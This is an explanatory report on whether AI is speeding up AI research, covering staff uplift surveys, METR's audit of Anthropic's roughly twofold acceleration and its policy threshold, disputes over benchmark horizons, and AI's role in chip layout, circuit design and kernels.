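In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people in its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so the answers should exclude the extra work people do only because AI makes it easy, which inflates counts of code. But with Greenblatt's exponent, a fourfold uplift would make research 2.1 times as fast, which is more than Anthropic believed it had achieved even five months later. The simplest explanation is that the staff overestimated their uplift.

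OpenAI instead asked 101 research staff about a trade-off, and the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. If 60 people with the agents are worth at least as much as 100 without them, the agents multiply the team's labour by at least 1.7. Respondents may have assumed they could fall back on older agents, in which case the figure measures only the advantage of the newest ones. Asking about a trade-off is still useful because respondents must weigh AI against something whose value they know.

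Anthropic had earlier used a much smaller survey to support a safety conclusion. Its February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, partly because the model couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, this judgement depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had already reached the top scores on most of the automated tests.

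In May METR criticised the survey's small sample, question framing and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". With only 16 respondents, each answer is worth about 6 percentage points. Even if all 16 had answered "no", up to about one in six of their colleagues could plausibly have disagreed. METR also objected to the argument, because AI could greatly accelerate research, and so create risk, before it could fully replace a researcher.

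METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. It assessed Anthropic's next report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again rated the catastrophic risk as low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

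### Real work and benchmark horizons

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the companies' records contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. At 80% success, the time horizon for real work at Google is 9 minutes, while extrapolating from METR's benchmark gives roughly six hours, 41 times as long. For OpenAI, the horizon is 16 minutes and the extrapolation gives roughly nine hours, 33 times as long. The 16-minute figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for impossible or ambiguous requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts had implied.

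The rates in OpenAI's November post allow a rough check. METR's time-horizon curve has two unknowns, so the success rates for two lengths of task are enough to solve it. With 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of OpenAI's two bands (on a logarithmic scale), the results are:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Length of task at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

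The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because this calculation does not adjust for bad requests and extrapolates to tasks far shorter than two hours. The calculation does support Naam's point that the 80% horizon has grown slowly. The 50% horizon grew faster, increasing 2.6-fold in seven months. It doubled about every five months, not far from the 3.6 months METR found on its benchmark. Agents at OpenAI have become much better at long tasks but are still unreliable on short ones.

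One reply to Naam is that the companies' figures estimate how long tasks would take their own staff, while METR timed people who were new to the code and therefore slower. At 50% success, METR's longest horizon for a public model, 27 hours, is about 12 times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes, so familiarity with the code could explain the whole gap. At 80% success it probably can't, because a three- to fourfold difference would remain even if experts were ten times as fast, the most that Naam accepts.

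Ambiguous requests could explain some of the remainder. Benchmark tasks have a clear goal and a known solution, but a colleague's message may omit something essential or ask for the impossible. If one in ten requests at OpenAI were impossible to fulfill, the same calculation for the other nine would give an 80% horizon of 26 minutes instead of 16. The 50% horizon would rise proportionately less, from 2 hours 13 minutes to about 3 hours. Horizons at high success rates are therefore a poor way to compare clearly specified tasks with vague ones, especially since a person given the same vague message might not succeed 80% of the time either.

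These replies defend the benchmark as a measure of what AI can do, but Naam's figures are more relevant to replacing staff, because an agent that takes over a job saves a company only the time its own experienced employee would have spent. AI could still make researchers much more productive even if its horizons at 80% success are short, since a researcher running four agents can discard a failed attempt or fix it with one correction, provided somebody notices the failure.

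## An outside audit: has AI progress itself become faster?

A company can hand most of its coding to AI without improving its models any faster if the remaining work limits the pace. To find out whether progress itself had sped up, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of AI. Outsiders can partly check the speed-up against public benchmark scores, but they can check very little of the evidence about its cause because Anthropic removed most of it before publication.

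### What METR saw and what it could publish

The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published it on 5 November. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

METR interviewed about 15 key Anthropic staff and saw data on training compute, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and past efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning. It also saw headcount, code counts, staff surveys, spending on AI agents, and records of who was credited with particular advances. The interviews covered a wide but predefined range of topics that excluded the most sensitive ones, and in a few cases Anthropic also withheld sensitive data. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring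 this acceleration met METR often, collected data and did some of the analysis. METR could hardly have understood the records without this help, but the help also made it partly dependent on the company it was auditing.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its conclusions depended on that material. METR acknowledges that readers must therefore trust its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence also has several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations are unsure how it fits together.

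Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish argued that an exact account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, but accepted that omitting it makes METR's work harder to check. McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

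### How the capability index works

The main public evidence is a rise in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). An index is necessary because no single benchmark stays useful for long enough. A test that was hard for models in 2024 may be too easy to distinguish between models in 2026, and early models would have scored close to zero on the tests that are useful now.

Epoch AI's method gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale. In terms of odds, the expected score is

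odds of success = e^(α(C − D))

where α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Two models don't need to have taken the same tests, provided that other models and benchmarks link them.

Suppose one benchmark has a difficulty of 130, another has 150, and α is 0.1 for both. A model with a capability of 140 should score 73% on the easier benchmark and 27% on the harder one. A model at 150 should score 88% and 50%. The ten-point difference between the models adds 15 percentage points on the easier benchmark and 23 on the harder one, but it multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on both.

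To measure a speed-up, METR plotted each model's index against time and compared the slope before October 2025 with the slope afterwards. If the index had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19 a year, the speed-up would be 1.9. This result doesn't depend on the size of a point or on where the scale starts, but the method assumes that a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down.

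METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It estimated that Anthropic made as much progress in the year to October 2026 as in the previous two years, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

The estimate relies heavily on unreleased models. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended in July, August to September, and September to October respectively. According to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes research and podcasts on AI risk, METR repeated the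 calculation with other statistical methods, with other benchmark sets and with some models left out, and nearly every version still gave a speed-up of about two.

### The index, the overall judgement and AI's share

METR published three estimates that news reports often run together.

| Estimate | Best guess | Uncertainty | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the slope of the index | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) | Benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models |
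| Overall speed-up on well-specified tasks | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR | Judgement from all the evidence, much of it redacted |
| Share of the current speed-up due to AI | About 80% | Very uncertain | Judgement, mostly from redacted evidence |

The interval for the index allows for scatter in the scores, but not for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing or that the earlier period was unusually slow. METR's overall range is wider because it allows for both. Most of the METR staff who worked on the project accept the estimate of about two, but METR reports considerable disagreement among them.

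If AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress and progress has doubled in speed overall, Anthropic would still be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution. The 80% applies only to the speed-up as of October 2026. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when progress first accelerated in late 2025.

### Why METR ruled out training compute

The yearly growth in Anthropic's training compute can't by itself explain the steeper line, because compute was already growing before October 2025 and the earlier slope includes its effect. Faster growth in compute could have steepened the line, but METR has seen the company's figures and is confident that this was not the cause.

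According to 80,000 Hours, METR doubts that a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have kept the acceleration going for a year, though any of them might have started it. AI fits the timing better, because the index began to rise faster at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours, and AI's role in research has grown since. One researcher told METR that colleagues had found promising directions entirely by giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing which worked.

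According to METR, AI still contributes mainly as an assistant, though there are signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. As McCandlish summarises METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Timing is fairly weak evidence, because index growth has changed before for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best score on the public version of the index, which covers all companies, rose 90% faster after April 2024. That change is about as large as the one METR found. It roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. Claude was writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code at the time, so AI research assistants are an unlikely explanation. A change of slope can show that something important happened,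 but identifying the cause takes other evidence, most of which is redacted in this case.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

Another way to test the explanation is to ask how much help from AI it would take to double the pace of progress, and whether AI plausibly helps researchers that much. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from the doubling in three steps.

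Overall progress comes from better methods and more training compute. To double the pace of progress while compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast, because they have to supply all of the extra progress. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Genewein and colleagues use industry-wide growth factors that give a similar answer. If methods improve threefold a year and hardware adds a factor of 3.75, doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve 34-fold a year, which is 3.2 times as fast on a logarithmic scale.

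Finding better methods takes both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and can partly replace each other (σ = 1), research speed grows with the square root of labour, so improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate is that a tenfold uplift would be needed by October 2026.

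In informal Slack polls that month, Anthropic staff estimated their own uplift with the best internal model at about 12. Infobae reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a more productive individual doesn't make the whole company proportionally faster.

Even an accurate figure of 12 wouldn't show whether progress had doubled, because estimates of the uplift needed for that vary so much. Anthropic's staff had put their uplift at about four, and in the spring the company estimated that doubling its progress would take roughly ten times as much, or about 40, far more than 12. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that making researchers work 40 times as fast would do much more than double progress. With Greenblatt's exponent, an uplift of 12 would make research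 almost four times as fast. METR finds the interviews and surveys consistent with a doubling, but estimates of how uplift affects progress differ so much that the same evidence would be consistent with many other results too.

### The search for bottlenecks

Feedback can speed up progress only until something else limits it. METR examined whether a shortage of algorithmic improvements, training compute, compute for experiments, or data could limit progress over the next 12 months. It found no evidence that any of these would be a significant obstacle, and concluded that there was a serious risk of still faster acceleration.

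METR isn't confident in this view. Its picture of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it warns that it may be missing important ones. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't examine the reasoning. This is a loss for the theory of self-improvement, because published estimates of whether extra AI labour can make up for a shortage of experiment compute range from "easily" to "not at all", and Anthropic's records could probably narrow that range.

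The forecast also assumes that Anthropic keeps adding chips. With growing compute, progress can stay fast for a year even if r, the returns to research effort, is below 1. The absence of a bottleneck is therefore not evidence that the software loop could sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips.

### Ord's estimate of 1.4

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts the benchmark scores but interprets them differently. According to 80,000 Hours, he argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. On his reading, the data without Mythos show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

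In the example of an index that rose by 10 points a year and then by 19, a one-time jump of five points would leave 14 points of ordinary progress, a speed-up of 1.4. Ord's reading therefore requires Mythos to have gained about half a year's progress, at the old pace, from its size alone. That is plausible for a much larger model. But developers often move to larger training runs, so the earlier period may contain jumps as well, in which case removing only the later one would make the speed-up look too small.

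If progress made a one-off jump, later models should follow a line that is higher than the old one but not much steeper. thezvi argues that the public models alone are consistent with a single step at Mythos, with the same pace before and after, but that the unreleased models rule this out. The unreleased models are weaker evidence against Ord, who accepts that progress has become faster and disputes only how much faster. Three models that finished training within about four months are too few to distinguish a slope of 1.4 from one of 1.9.

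Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the test scores are not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the only part of the analysis that Anthropic left unredacted. METR adds that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a good reason to give METR's estimate more weight than the graph alone would justify, particularly since METR had expected diminishing returns to make a large acceleration unlikely. But it can't persuade anyone who doubts METR's judgement, because nobody outside the two organisations can check that evidence.

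### Comparison with rival companies

Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. According to 80,000 Hours, METR suggests this could be because Anthropic was catching up, or because its earlier models were less closely tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' models were.

Either would make the earlier slope too low as a baseline. If the index rose by 10 points a year from 2024 to 2025 but Anthropic's underlying progress was worth 12, the later 19 points would be a 1.6-fold speed-up instead of a 1.9-fold one. A company that is catching up can also use methods that others have already shown to work, so it should slow down somewhat once it draws level. METR lists an unusually slow early period among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

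The economist Karthik Tadepalli, who had no access to the redacted evidence, checked METR's result against public data. Tadepalli expected to find reasons to doubt the doubling but ended up convinced of it. This is useful support, though more for the existence of a speed-up than for METR's explanation of it, because public scores don't show who or what did the research.

The choice of benchmarks matters too. Epoch AI looked for an earlier acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found one in all but an index built from a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML. Several curves fitted the other three measures almost equally well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise rate.

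### Tasks that are easy to check

The index consists mostly of tasks whose answers a program can verify, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. A shift of effort towards reinforcement learning could therefore raise the index faster than it raises other abilities. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* emphasises that reliable task lengths have grown slowly in OpenAI's own records, which gives some reason to think that progress on ordinary work has sped up less.

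The index can also understate progress. METR notes that AI's scores in mathematics have not sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that defeated mathematicians for decades. A benchmark with a fixed set of questions can't measure that kind of progress. METR says its estimate could be too low, partly because there is evidence that the index sometimes understates real-world impact, and partly because there are signs that some growth rates have recently risen further.

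The most important tasks for recursive self-improvement are those that make up AI research. Writing and speeding up code are well-specified tasks that the index probably covers well, unlike choosing experiments and designing good tests. A doubling on the index could therefore come with a large gain in the labour available for research without an equal gain in the judgement needed to direct it.

### Greater inputs or a stronger loop

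Some critics accept that progress is faster but doubt that feedback from AI is the reason. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* describes several sceptics, including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both writing in a personal capacity. The sceptics complained that the redactions left too little evidence for a rigorous finding, and that Anthropic's spending on compute seemed to be growing even faster than its capabilities.

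Suppose a company used to double its research inputs every year, and now quadruples them. If its progress also becomes twice as fast, each doubling of inputs still yields the same amount of progress, and research has become no more productive. If inputs have grown even faster than that for the same speedup, research has become less productive. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson mentions this interpretation, in which METR's result is a sign of diminishing returns to money and hardware. His other possible explanations include a one-time jump, companies optimising for the metrics, and a shift of training compute to reinforcement learning.

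Anthropic did have more money to spend on compute. Todd wrote in the spring, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that the company's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. METR's finding about compute is only a partial answer to the objection, because it concerns the compute used for training. A company can buy more compute for experiments and research agents without training its models on more chips.

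The dispute is partly about how to classify the work of AI agents. When Anthropic runs thousands of extra agents, an accountant would record higher spending on compute, while METR would count the agents' research as AI's contribution. Both descriptions can be correct, but they lead to different expectations if spending stops growing. If most of the acceleration comes from buying more agent time and more experiments, it should fade, but if it comes from each generation of models being better at research, it could continue for a while on the same chips. METR saw figures for headcount and agent spending that might help to separate these two sources, but the published evidence does not.

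### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

The size of the speed-up matters in practice because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to what the company's models can do, includes a threshold for it. According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automating research caused the speed-up, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic planned to have made its models much harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development, by the time it met the threshold.

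In its August risk report, Anthropic stated that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2" and that its models had not reached the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, according to 80,000 Hours, but the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from 2. METR also reviewed public and private versions of the August report, and KSL quotes its finding that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

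Shortly before METR published its findings, Anthropic disclosed in its stock-market listing paperwork that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from its current models.

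The policy applies whether Anthropic observes a doubling or only expects one, so the company's obligations are the same either way. But the statement adds less to METR's evidence if Anthropic only expects to double its pace, because that wouldn't confirm that it already has. Anthropic and METR could also agree on every score and still disagree about the threshold, because their baselines differ. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered, while METR compares it with March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic once sustained a faster pace than it did in those months, a speed-up of 1.9 by METR's measure would be smaller by the policy's. McCandlish has promised a report with the company's own analysis of its pace and its position under the policy. When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it said only that it was evaluating the implications.

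## Case reports: AI that designs chips and the code that runs on them

METR's audit covered models and the research behind them, while the evidence about chips comes mostly from companies and engineers describing their own projects. By late 2026, AI had improved circuits now working in manufactured chips and had written programs that run parts of a model faster than experts' versions. But each cycle of chip improvement is slow, because making a chip and putting it to use takes about a year after the design is finished.

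### From an idea to a working chip

Engineers start with the architecture, which sets what computing units and memory a chip has and how data move between them. They then describe the logic in code, usually in a language called Verilog, which specifies what each circuit stores and computes in each clock cycle. They check this code against the specification by simulation or mathematical proof. Software then translates the code into logic gates and other small standard circuits, and the physical layout fixes the position of every circuit and wire. After final checks of timing and electrical behaviour, the company sends the layout to a factory, a step called tape-out.

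The first four stages overlap, so companies usually time them together. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years from concept to tape-out for an advanced chip. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that the norm used to be 18 months to two years. Fabrication then typically takes three months or more, and packaging, which joins the chip to its memory and connections, several more weeks. Engineers spend months more testing the first samples and preparing software before technicians install the chips in data centres.

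| Stage | What it produces | AI's part in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A plan of the chip | Explores options, but engineers decide |
| Logic description | Code for every circuit | Writes and rewrites code |
| Verification | Evidence that the code is correct | Writes tests and analyses failures |
| Physical layout | Positions of circuits and wires | Places large blocks and tunes layout software |
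| Fabrication and packaging | Finished chips | Little effect on the time needed |
| Testing and installation | Working computers | Writes test software and the programs that run models |

### AlphaChip: layout as a game

Google's AlphaChip places macros, the large ready-made blocks on a chip, most of which are memories. One of its test circuits, a small processor called Ariane, has 133 macros. They can be arranged on a grid of 1,000 squares in roughly 10^395 ways, so no program can try them all.

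AlphaChip treats the problem as a game for one player. A neural network places the macros one at a time on the squares of a grid. When it has placed them all, a conventional program pulls connected groups of small circuits towards each other to find positions for them, and a formula then scores the layout. With the weights that Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, used in their tests, the formula is

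cost = wire length + ½ · density + ½ · congestion

Long wires slow signals down and waste power. Density measures how tightly the layout packs circuits together, and congestion measures how many wires need the same space. The reward is the negative of the cost, and reinforcement learning adjusts the network over many games to increase that reward. The network can also be trained on other circuits first. On Ariane, an untrained network took 48 hours to approach the result that a pretrained one produced in 6.

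Because the reward comes only after the last macro is placed, the network gets little information about which placements were good. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) also points out that a layout's quality depends on things like power delivery, which a simple formula can miss. It proposes learning the reward from layouts by human experts.

Google researchers published AlphaChip in *Nature* in 2021. They reported that in under six hours it produced chip layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers on all the main measures. According to *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), Google later used AlphaChip layouts in its own AI chips, with ten in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. Google also used seven in a general-purpose processor.

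### The dispute over AlphaChip

Other engineers had trouble checking the result, partly because Google has never released all the data and code. In 2023 Cheng and colleagues reported that simulated annealing, a much older method, did better. Annealing makes random changes to a layout, such as swapping two blocks. It keeps changes that improve the layout and, early on, some that make it worse, which helps it escape layouts that no small change can improve.

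Goldie and colleagues replied that the critics had not tested their method. They said the critics had skipped the practice stage, which was like judging a Go program that had never seen a game. They said the critics had also used one-twentieth as many processes to collect experience, stopped training too early and chosen circuits based on older manufacturing technology.

Cheng and colleagues repeated the study to address these objections. They used the pre-trained network that Google released in 2024, ran about ten times as many processes to collect training data, trained for twice as long as recommended, and added circuits for a newer chip technology. Annealing still got the best score in six of nine tests, and versions of AlphaChip won the other three.

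The results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, also cast doubt on the score. The timing shortfall is the total of how late signals arrive across the circuit, so lower is better in every column.

| Method | Cost in the game | Wire | Power | Timing shortfall | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip with practice | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 4.57 W | 1,487 ns | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 4.51 W | 3,013 ns | 896 |
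| Commercial software | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 4.43 W | 356 ns | 2.6 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 4.47 W | 322 ns | (under 12 hours' work) |

On BlackParrot, the human layout had the worst score in the game but the best timing, while annealing's had the best score and the worst timing. A program could therefore score very well in this game and still lay out a poor chip. Google objects to the older technology used in this test, and Goldie and colleagues dispute that the score is a poor guide to chip quality. But human layouts also beat AlphaChip's on most final measures in five of the six tests on large circuits.

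Google's best evidence is that its own chip designers kept using the method. Goldie and colleagues argue that the company would not weaken a multi-billion-dollar chip project to support a research paper, and that the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts. They also report a blind internal comparison from 2020, in which AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, not counting ties. The commercial tools' licences forbid Google to publish the details, and the tools have changed since. *Nature* reviewed the paper again after complaints and upheld it in 2024, but that review can't show how AlphaChip compares with newer software.

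Both sides could be right. A network trained on Google's private circuits may do well on similar ones, while outsiders have little reason to prefer the public version to commercial software. Running Google's internal version on the public circuits would help settle the question. Until someone does, AlphaChip is good evidence that AI can produce layouts fit for a leading chip, but weak evidence that they are better than the alternatives.

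### Language models that write circuits

Newer systems work on the earlier stages, where the output is code. They use the same propose-and-check loop as AlphaEvolve, and conventional design software does the checking. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which dominate the market for design software, all sell or are preparing such agents. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) describes seven specialised agents due for general release by the end of the year.

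These companies report impressive speed-ups, but Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* finds that all the figures come from vendors or their customers and that the baselines differ. The autonomy labels are also imprecise. Cadence announced in June that its agent had reached "Level 5" autonomy, but one of its directors later said that this applied to a single domain and that most of the technology was at Level 4.

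Startups claim to have automated more of the design process. Kundu's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* reports that the startup Verkor gave its agent a 219-word specification and got back a complete processor layout 12 hours later. The processor would perform about as well as a cheap laptop chip from 2011. Verkor had only simulated it, using an academic model of a manufacturing process instead of a real factory's rules. In August another startup, Architect Labs, announced a chip developed almost entirely by AI. In the industry generally, however, engineers still make the fundamental decisions about what a chip does and how it works, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*.

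Companies also choose which results to publish, and quoting gains of "up to" some amount adds to the bias. Suppose a new tool is no better than the old one on average, but its results vary between circuits with a standard deviation of 5%. The best of 20 circuits would show a gain of about 9%. Companies rarely announce that they have abandoned a project. Case reports can therefore show that something is possible, especially when the chip exists and outsiders can test it, but they can't show how often such projects succeed or how large the typical gain is.

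### Results that reached silicon

The best-documented case from 2026 is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, which runs trained models but isn't meant for training new ones. OpenAI (2026) announced it in June with Broadcom, a chip company. By then, samples were already running models in the lab. Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) reports that OpenAI's team averaged fewer than 100 people.

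AI helped most with the chip's logic. The engineers wrote parts of the chip in a format that resembles ordinary code, which language models handle well, and a tool called XLS converted it to Verilog. Xataka's *Diseñar un chip de IA suele llevar años* adds that AI contributed much less to the physical layout, which depended largely on Broadcom and human engineers. OpenAI used standard commercial software for the final checks before tape-out.

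*Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* describes a redesigned multiplier that took up about 15% less space and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that changes proposed by its models shrank the standard circuits by 13% in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit, and it confirmed that the new circuits work in the finished chip. The saving for the whole chip is smaller. For example, if the standard circuits in the matrix unit filled 30% of the chip, shrinking them by 10% would free 3% of the chip's area.

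The results for the whole chip are much more impressive, but they don't measure what AI added to the design. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as comparable Nvidia systems at peak output. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) provides some outside support, describing a visit to the laboratory where the three ran their own benchmark on the chip. OpenAI credits the advantage largely to planning the chip, memory, network and software together, and its engineers did most of that work.

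It is also hard to tell how much time AI saved. OpenAI took nine months from the first logic code to tape-out. HotHardware compares this with the usual two to three years from concept to tape-out, but the two periods start at different points. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from hiring the first team members, which is a fairer comparison. The team also avoided some difficult technologies, such as stacking chips. Ho won't promise nine months for the next design, though he expects AI to speed up the work.

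AMD's chips are a harder test, because its engineers had already optimised them heavily. OpenAI reports improvements of up to 14% in power, performance and area on parts of AMD's leading graphics chip, made in less than five months when such progress normally takes about a year. Synopsys software checked that each rewritten circuit behaved as before. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it has sent for manufacture. OpenAI has not reported measurements from the finished silicon.

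### How much time faster design saves

Suppose AI cuts design from 12 months to 3, but fabrication and installation still take 12. The whole cycle falls from 24 months to 15. Design is four times as fast, but the whole cycle is only 1.6 times as fast, and even instant design would only double the cycle's speed. If each generation of chips does 1.5 times as much work per watt as the last, the shorter cycle raises the average annual gain from 22% to 38%.

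Twelve months is realistic for the later stages. Shan and colleagues' dates put Jalapeño's tape-out in late 2025. The first samples came back in May 2026, and OpenAI plans to begin installing the chip by the end of the year. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that only a limited number of systems will be in place by then, with more capacity in 2027.

Mistakes add further delay. WFTV's *AI agents take on coordination work in chip development* cites a 2026 industry survey in which 5% of respondents succeeded with their first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024. The survey's lead researcher warns against attributing the fall to a single cause, so the fall isn't evidence that AI tools introduce errors. But a second manufacturing round that took five months would use up more than half of the nine months saved in the example. Jalapeño also had a revised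 version, which reportedly does up to 25% more work per watt than the original.

Companies can overlap generations. OpenAI's second chip was nearing tape-out before the first had entered service. Overlapping lets a company release chips more often, but it doesn't shorten the feedback loop, because the first chip can't help run the AI that designs the second until it is installed. Replacing chips is also expensive. Ho told Tom's Hardware that a design only 2% better than the last would not be worth manufacturing.

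### Ricursive Intelligence

Goldie and Mirhoseini left Google and founded Ricursive Intelligence to automate chip design. Socher's startup, Recursive, is a different company. In its launch statement, Ricursive Intelligence (2025) says it aims to close the chip-design loop. SVDaily's *Ricursive Intelligence Scores $400 Million Series A* (2026) reports that less than two months later, investors put in $300 million at a $4 billion valuation.

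Layout software usually divides a chip into dozens of blocks and optimises each separately. Ricursive says it optimises the whole chip at once, which could find arrangements that cross block boundaries. According to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026), Goldie hopes to design a chip in a week. In the example above, cutting design from three months to one week would shorten the full cycle only from 15 months to a little over 12. Goldie's better argument is that cheap design would let companies make specialised chips for uses that can't justify the expense today, including individual AI applications.

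Goldie also expects demand for compute to grow at least 10,000-fold in five years, or more than sixfold a year. The computation a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year, according to Genewein and colleagues, and at that rate it would grow less than eightfold in five years. So even if chip design improved greatly, software and many more chips would have to meet most of the demand.

CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* noted in January that Ricursive had neither a commercial chip nor public benchmarks. In November the company released Ripple-65B, a general-purpose version of the language model it uses for chip design. DonanımHaber's *Google'ın eski çip mimarları, sıfırdan çip tasarlayabilen yapay zekâ geliştirdi* reports that Ripple outscored much larger American open models on a test of programming agents. This result suggests that Ricursive can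 train a capable model cheaply, but it doesn't show how good the company's chips are.

### Kernels: faster chips without new silicon

AI can get more performance out of existing chips by improving their kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's operations on a particular chip. This is the fastest way for AI to make hardware more effective, because a company can start using a better kernel within days.

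A kernel optimiser changes how the chip does a calculation while keeping the result the same, apart from small rounding differences. It may cut a large matrix into tiles that fit in the fast memory beside the calculating units, divide the tiles among the chip's cores, or load the next tile while the chip works on the current one. It can also fuse operations. Suppose a model multiplies a billion numbers by a constant and then adds another constant. Two separate kernels would each read every number from memory and write the result back. A fused kernel does both steps with one read and one write per number, so it takes half the time if memory is the bottleneck.

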